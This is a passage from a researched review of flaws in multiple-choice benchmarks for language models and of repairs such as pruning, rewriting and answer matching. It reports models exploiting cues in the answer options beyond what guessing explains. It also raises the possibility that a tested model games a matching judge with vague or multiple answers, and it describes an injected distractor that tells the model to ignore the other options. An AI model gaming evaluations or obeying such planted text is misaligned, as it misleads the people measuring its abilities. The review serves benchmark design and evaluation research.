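The figure was about 20% to 40% when the model saw all the options in a list, and 50% to 60% when the researchers scored each option separately as a continuation of the question. Training models to follow instructions lowered it in all but one comparison. It was also generally lower for larger models, most clearly when the options were scored separately. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not help, and often raised the figure when the options were in a list.

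Cho and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that differences among the options determine 20% to 60% of the models' answers, independently of the question. The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion, as these three invented items show:

| Lead with the question blank (Δchoice) | Added by the question (Δquestion) | Final lead | Choice sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
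| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

In the second row, the question favours the option that the model already preferred, and that option would still come first without the earlier preference. The earlier preference changes which of the two options comes first only in the third row, but the measure counts the items in both rows.

Leaving the question blank can also change how a model behaves simply because the incomplete item looks unlike what the model was trained on, as Elazar and colleagues point out. The model's score for an option without the question therefore may not show what that option contributes when the question is there.

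For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, choice sensitivity seems to reflect different things in different formats. With the options in a list, 24% of its answers were choice sensitive, and 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of its other answers. With each option scored separately, 52% were choice sensitive, and only 32% of those were correct. The preference for certain options often reflects knowledge or a useful cue when the options are listed, but when they are scored separately it probably reflects how long or common a phrase is, which usually has little to do with the question.

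Cho and colleagues also tested the options' influence more directly by replacing one distractor with an absurd one. In HellaSwag, with the options scored separately, Llama chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of items, even though the context was visible. In MMLU, with the options in a list, the new distractor contained an instruction to ignore the other options and a claim that it was the best answer. Llama picked it 27% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 11.5 points. These results show that an option's wording can override the question, but ordinary tests don't contain such options.

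To remove this influence, the researchers propose a score called NPSQ, for Normalized Probability Shift by the Question. If P₀ is an option's probability without the question and P₁ its probability with it, the score is:

(log P₁ − log P₀) / (−log P₀)

The option with the largest score counts as the model's answer. Every option scores zero if the question changes nothing, so a preference the model already has without the question doesn't raise an option's score. Under this rule, "Hello, everyone." was almost never the answer.

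NPSQ can also reject an answer that the model gives for good reasons, which is the subtraction problem within a single item. Suppose the correct option's probability is 80% without the question and 70% with it, while a distractor's rises from 10% to 20%. The model still strongly favours the correct option, but NPSQ selects the distractor because the distractor scores 0.30 and the correct option scores −0.60.

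### Working backwards from the options

A model can also use the options together with the question. Here is an invented example:

Which number solves x³ − 4x = 15?

A) 2
B) 3
C) 4
D) 5

Someone who can't solve the equation can try each number and find that 3 works, because 27 − 12 = 15. Without the question, the four numbers provide almost no clue to the answer. Choices-only accuracy on such questions could be at chance even though the options make the questions much easier to answer.

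Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to separate these effects. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, presenting the items in five main ways:

- the options without the question
- the question and options together, before the model reasons
- the question without options, for a free answer
- the question first, with the options added only after the model has reasoned
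- a version in which "No other option is correct" replaces one of the options

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to give a free-form answer. The gap was larger for reasoning models.

Guessing accounts for some of this, so the researchers corrected for it. A model that has accuracy A on free answers, and guesses among *k* options whenever it doesn't know, should score A + (1 − A)/*k* on the multiple-choice version. They call any accuracy above this "exploitation". For example, a model that scores 60% on free answers should score 70% with four options. If it scores 90% instead, its exploitation is 20 points.

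Nearly every model scored higher than guessing would predict, and reasoning models generally showed the most exploitation. However, a high score on free answers limits how much exploitation the measure can show. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% on free answers, so its exploitation on four-option items could not exceed 17 points even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

Some of the gap could come from models that reach a slightly wrong answer and pick the closest option, but this explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Grading may explain some of the rest, because the program that marked the answers given without options compared numbers and formulas, and could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

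To isolate working backwards, Raman and colleagues compared how models did when they saw the options from the start with how they did when they saw them only after reasoning. Models that saw the options late had to pick a letter immediately, and were marked correct if either their free answer or their letter was right. The researchers then subtracted each model's gain over guessing when it saw the options alone. Most reasoning models can't answer without reasoning, so this comparison covers the ordinary models and the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off for the last step.

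All but one of these models still gained from seeing the options early, and the Qwen3 models gained the most. The calculation subtracts choices-only gains, which probably makes the estimate too low, since a model might have answered many of those items correctly without using any cue in the options.

Reasoning models still used the options when these were shown later, provided the models could reason again after seeing them. When they could, and got credit if either answer was correct, they did better than when they saw the options from the start. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the reasoning and the choice separately.

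More recent chatbots also do better when given options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers that six chatbots gave to the same news questions, one with five options and one without. The chatbots scored 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Guessing would account for roughly six points of the difference, leaving about ten. The chatbots may have gained some of those ten by recognising answers they could not produce unaided, and some by ruling out wrong options.

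Options can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on what characters in a story believe, including what one character thinks another believes. On HiToM, the test with the longest chains of such beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better without the options. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models had been looking for the most likely match among the options instead of working out what each character believed. A model can therefore rely heavily on the options without gaining from them, and the difference between its scores with and without the options shows only their net effect.

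### Giveaways that need both parts

A test may contain giveaways even if models score at chance from the options alone, because a cue may appear only when the question and options are together. For example, the question "What does a barometer measure?" could have the options "barometric pressure", "humidity", "wind speed" and "temperature". A test-taker who has never heard of a barometer can match "barometer" to "barometric", but a model that sees only the options cannot use this cue.

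Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example by adding code words to SNLI. They put one word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the two words together revealed the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
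| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column contains every label once, so neither word alone predicts the label. A model that sees both words can get a perfect score without understanding either sentence.

The researchers also looked for such cues in the real SNLI data. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. When they trained it with the last noun of the premise as well, it scored 74.6%. That 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the first model's errors.

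In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The second model correctly chose "contradiction", probably because people in the training examples tended to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because "camera" does not contradict the hypothesis. But the word is still a reasonable clue about the scene, so some of the 4.5 points may not come from accidents of how people wrote the test.

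## Which repairs to language benchmarks work?

I-RAVEN's designers removed RAVEN's giveaway by changing how one program made the wrong answers. The giveaways in language benchmarks come from the habits of many writers, human and machine, so there is no single program to correct. Designers have tried deleting the worst items, rewriting the options, checking items before release and removing the options altogether. Deleting, rewriting and checking usually fix the flaw the designers were looking for but leave others. Removing the options takes away every cue they contain, but many questions don't make sense without them.

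### Deleting the items that leak

Deleting the items that models can answer from the options alone is the simplest repair. The remaining items keep their original wording, so nobody has to check new facts. But a filter removes only the cues it can detect.

Chizhov and colleagues found many faulty items in HellaSwag and made a corrected subset, GoldenSwag. When prompted without extra training, models that see only the endings do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But after Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the endings, it did better on GoldenSwag, choosing correctly 93% of the time compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

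Part of the rise may come from a real improvement in the benchmark, because GoldenSwag seems to have fewer items with more than one correct answer. In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues estimated that such items make up 18% of HellaSwag and 4% of GoldenSwag. If the trained model gets half of them right, because it cannot tell which correct ending the designers marked, it must get about 95% of the other items right to score 87% on HellaSwag. The same rates would give it 93% on GoldenSwag. However, Chizhov and colleagues found more than one correct ending in only 8% of HellaSwag items, which would explain about half of the rise at most. A model that recognises machine-written text could also reject a machine-written ending that happens to be correct. It would then get more than half of these items right, and removing them would explain less of the rise.

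Large differences in length between the options are less common in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag (43% of items, down from 52%), but grammatical mismatches between question and options are more common (79%, up from 68%). BenchMarker found shortcuts in 34% of GoldenSwag items and 31% of HellaSwag items. The main audit's figure for HellaSwag is much lower, at 14%, so these two percentages are informative only relative to each other.

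In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had removed text about potentially dangerous biology. They then tested whether the models lacked that knowledge using WMDP-Bio, 1,273 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological threats. A model that guessed well from the options would seem to know more than it did, so they used three models to filter the questions.

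The three models answered WMDP-Bio from the options alone, and two of them scored just over 50%. All three were right on 405 questions, although three independent guessers would all be right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues deleted those 405 questions and kept the other 868. These are the scores of some models that could see the questions:

| Model | All questions | Deleted questions | Remaining questions |
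|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' model, full training data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' model, most heavily filtered training data | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Every score was lower on the remaining questions than on the full set, but the effect the researchers cared about, that of filtering the training data, hardly changed. Filtering lowered the model's chance-corrected score from 0.37 to 0.20 on all the questions and from 0.24 to 0.13 on the remaining ones, a loss of almost half in both cases.

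Training on the filtered data lowered the model's score by 24 points on the deleted questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. If the wording alone had given away the answers to the deleted questions, a model that had learned less biology should have done almost as well on them. Many of them therefore probably did test biology. A filter that removes every question a capable model can guess may remove good questions along with bad ones.

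Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options may not stop a stronger model. After Ovcharov removed the Ukrainian exam items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, GPT-5.6 still answered about half of the rest that way.

### Pruning by style

Namjoo and colleagues avoid relying on any particular language model by measuring only style. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, uses the same six features with which they had examined the two-option TruthfulQA, such as negation, hedging and length. It measures the leak by how often a simple classifier rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which would be 50% if style revealed nothing. This measure is called the AUC. The procedure has four steps:

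1. Train the classifier on the six features and calculate the AUC on pairs of answers held out from training.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern in the whole test.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier, and repeat until the AUC reaches a chosen target.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that would not push the AUC above the target again.

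The score in the second step is:

sum of (size of the feature's weight in the classifier × size of the gap between the two answers)

The score counts only features whose gap runs in the same direction as in the whole test. Suppose correct answers are usually longer and contain more negative words. In one pair, the correct answer is shorter but has two standard deviations more negative words. If the weight for negative words is 0.8, they add 1.6 to the score, and length adds nothing. Deleting the highest-scoring pairs leaves pairs whose differences largely cancel out.

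With a target of 53%, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. The AUC fell from 71.5% to 52.8%, and the classifier's accuracy on single answers fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Retraining after each deletion was essential, because the AUC never fell below 58% when the researchers scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order. They also tried AFLite, an older filter that deletes the items classifiers predict most easily from a language model's numerical representation of the answers. With the same number of pairs left, the AUC was 60%.

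The deletions changed what the test covers. Only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions remained, while all 11 pairs about confusion over location did. Removing the negation cue removes many superstition questions because their true answers are often negative. The pruned test's ranking of 14 models still had a correlation of 0.915 with the full test's ranking. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set.

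Namjoo and colleagues also used the pruned set to train classifiers that judge whether an answer is true. They tested the classifiers on the 131 pairs with reversed style, in which false answers look like TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers of this kind improved significantly. Training on random subsets of the same size did not help the Llama classifier, so its gain came from the selection of pairs.

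The six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong after training on the pruned set. Its remaining preference was weak but in the same direction as before, and even a weak preference decides the answer when two options differ greatly in style. The researchers acknowledge that pruning by six features does not guarantee that a test is free of other cues.

### Rewriting the options

In January 2025, TruthfulQA's designers cut the options for each question to two and chose the incorrect one by hand. This removed the odd-one-out cue, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model still chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this may be knowledge, because readers can recognise many of TruthfulQA's answers as true or false without the question. Wording must also contribute, since Namjoo and colleagues' six features contain no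 facts and still separated many of the correct answers from the incorrect ones. With contrast pairs, a system that sees only the options could score no better than 50%, but few existing questions can be paired.

MMLU-Pro adds options instead of removing them. BenchMarker tested ten models with the questions shown, and they averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop, because the chance-corrected score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59.

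The new distractors also had faults. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that was correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but a language model had added the equivalent "does not change" as a distractor.

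An implausible distractor makes an item easier to guess, while a second correct answer makes it harder for a reason unrelated to knowledge. If a model that would otherwise answer correctly picks each of the two correct options half the time, it loses half the marks on those items. The extra 12% of items with this fault would then account for six points of the 16-point drop, or more than a third.

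These percentages are estimates, because language models did the checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best judges of writing errors in the study, agreed with people on 82% of judgements about benchmark items. A judge that always answered "no error" would have agreed with them on 74%.

MMLU-Redux, a narrower revision of MMLU, corrected ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The ten models' average score rose from 79% to 81%, and BenchMarker found about as many writing errors and shortcuts as before. Correcting the key made the marking fairer but did not make the answers harder to guess from the options.

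Language models can also rewrite faulty items, but in BenchMarker's tests they often replaced one error with another. Balepur and colleagues gave three models items from TruthfulQA together with a list of the writing errors in each, and asked for a corrected version. Before rewriting, 97% of the items had two or more errors. These are the results afterwards:

| Model that rewrote the items | Two or more errors | No errors | At least one new error |
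|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The models improved many items but introduced a new error into more than half of the items they rewrote. The researchers used a simple prompt, and they recommend repeated rounds of rewriting and checking, which might work better.

### Catching flaws before release

Educators have long used written rules to prevent such errors. BenchMarker's 19 rules come from a rubric that has been used for about two decades, mostly in higher education. Under several of these rules, each option must fit the grammar of the question, the distractors must be plausible, only one option may be correct, and no option should stand out by its length.

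An item that breaks two or more of that rubric's rules is considered unacceptable. Balepur and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of items are unacceptable in seven of the 12 benchmarks they audited. Benchmarks built from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or language models. The researchers separately surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

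Models can still answer many questions from the options alone when a test follows the rules for writing good questions. ARC and MMLU both come from student exams, and BenchMarker's models correctly answered about half of each this way. But BenchMarker found fewer shortcuts in them than in PIQA, which crowd workers wrote. This fits the idea that writing questions well reduces shortcuts, but the tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

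Some of the rules are easy to automate. Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EgoTools*, did this for a test of 1,000 eight-option questions about videos of people using tools, filmed from the user's point of view. A program looked for these problems in each item:

- options such as "all of the above"
- duplicate or nearly identical options
- an option that contains the correct answer or merely rearranges its words
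- too many words shared between the question and the correct answer
- a correct answer much longer or shorter than the distractors

The program also checked whether the correct answer appeared too often in certain positions across the test, and the researchers shuffled the final order of the options.

For length, the program calculated:

z = (length of the correct answer − average length of the distractors) / standard deviation of the distractors' lengths

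A length check flagged any item whose correct answer was more than 1.5 standard deviations longer or shorter than the average distractor (a z above 1.5 or below −1.5). If the seven distractors average 40 characters with a standard deviation of 8, a correct answer of 60 characters has a z of 2.5 and is flagged. In an earlier version of the test, z averaged about 2.21, so choosing the longest option would often have worked. After the repairs, the average was −0.15 and every item was within the limits.

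Tian and colleagues repaired faulty items where they could instead of deleting them. They also used models that were not shown the video to find suspicious items, but did not choose which items to keep based on whether a particular model answered them correctly. This makes the test less likely to be hard only for the model used to filter it.

The checks controlled length and position, but models could still answer many of the questions without the video. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.7% when given only the question and options, compared with 51.7% when also given 64 frames and 12.5% for guessing. After correction for chance, it kept about three quarters of its score without the video. The experiment shows that a test can pass all these checks and still not require the evidence it is supposed to test. It doesn't show how much the options alone reveal, because the model was also given the question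 and its success may come partly from common sense about tools.

### Removing the options

A model cannot use cues in the options if it never sees them. The difficulty is marking what it writes instead, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, which works in three steps:

1. Give the model the question without any options.
2. Let it write an answer in its own words.
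3. Give a second model the question, the answer and a reference answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing.

In answer matching, the second model compares the response with a reference answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. When a language model is used as a judge, which is more common, it has no reference answer and must work out whether the response is correct.

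Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can mark free responses reliably. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the researchers compared each marking method's verdicts with the program's, using Scott's pi:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

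The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If *p* is the average share of answers that the two methods mark as correct, the agreement expected by chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For example, suppose a model can answer 50% of the problems without seeing the options, and can pick the right option on those and another 30%. The free-response and multiple-choice results agree on 70% of the problems. The average share marked as correct is 65%, so the expected agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and pi is (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.34. Pi is low even though the model picks the right option on every problem it can answer freely.

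These are the results on MATH:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as correct or incorrect | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the highest probability after the question | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the answer.

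The comparison favours answer matching in one respect, because the matching model and the program marked the same written responses, while the multiple-choice score came from a new attempt in a different format. Some disagreement would be likely even if the options gave no clues to the answer. The 0.26 therefore shows how poorly success with the options predicts success without them. It is not an error rate for marking letters, since marking letters is trivial.

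Two methods can give similar average scores while disagreeing on individual problems. When the model judged each option separately, its estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But pi was only 0.43, so the two methods often gave credit for different problems.

A lower score doesn't prove that a test is better. O'Brien and colleagues tried scoring options by their probability on WMDP-Bio, after excluding 197 questions that didn't suit this format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3%, against 72.4% on the ordinary version. But on MATH, this way of scoring had almost no relation to whether the model could produce the answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest one reason is that the model has no chance to reason first. The lower score on WMDP-Bio may therefore not mean that the new scoring removed shortcuts.

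### Matching answers in ordinary language

Mathematical answers are easy to compare, so the researchers also tested answer matching on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. People marked 800 responses from four models, using web searches and calculators and spending more than a minute on each. The researchers kept only questions that two annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

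On both tests, the larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human marker about as well as another human did. The much smaller Qwen3-4B came close. Models acting as judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting answers that people had rejected.

The human markers often lacked the expertise to answer the questions, so they too compared each response with the reference answer. The results show that a model can do this comparison about as well as a person, but not that the reference answers are right. An error in the answer key would mislead both people and models.

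Answer matching also changed how models ranked. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Some smaller commercial models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. The researchers suggest that developers tuned these commercial models for conversation, where users expect a written answer.

Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested reached 60%. Lucky guesses among four options would account for about ten points of that model's drop. The models were all available by mid-2025, so their scores don't show how hard the questions are for current models.

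Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more in total than running the multiple-choice tests, and with Llama-4 Scout it could cost less. The saving comes from models writing shorter responses when they aren't given options. When they are given options, they typically try to solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't listed, they try again or work through the options one by one.

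### Where answer matching fails

Many multiple-choice questions have a single correct answer only when the options are shown. Without the list, "Which of these animals is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers, and a model that replies "a horse" would be marked wrong if the reference answer is "a bat". Chandak and colleagues kept only specific questions with a single answer, which removed more than half of them. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics, so the converted tests cover a different mix of subjects from the originals.

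A list of reference answers would help with some of the lost questions, but not with tasks such as translation, summarisation, programming and mathematical proof, which have too many good answers to list and need other kinds of marking. Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can look for a loop, while a comparison with one reference network would reject most correct answers.

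The matching model can also make mistakes, which a model under test might exploit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings stayed stable when they changed the matching model, and saw no sign that matching models favoured their own answers, but they did not test deliberate attempts to exploit the matching model. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, because doing well only under answer matching would be suspicious.

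Answer matching depends on capable matching models, which are recent. Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, agreed with human markers only about as well as multiple choice did. Several newer benchmarks now use answer matching, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts online. BrowseComp's designers asked their question writers for short, indisputable answers that would not change over time. Chandak and colleagues expect writing such questions to be easier than writing better distractors.
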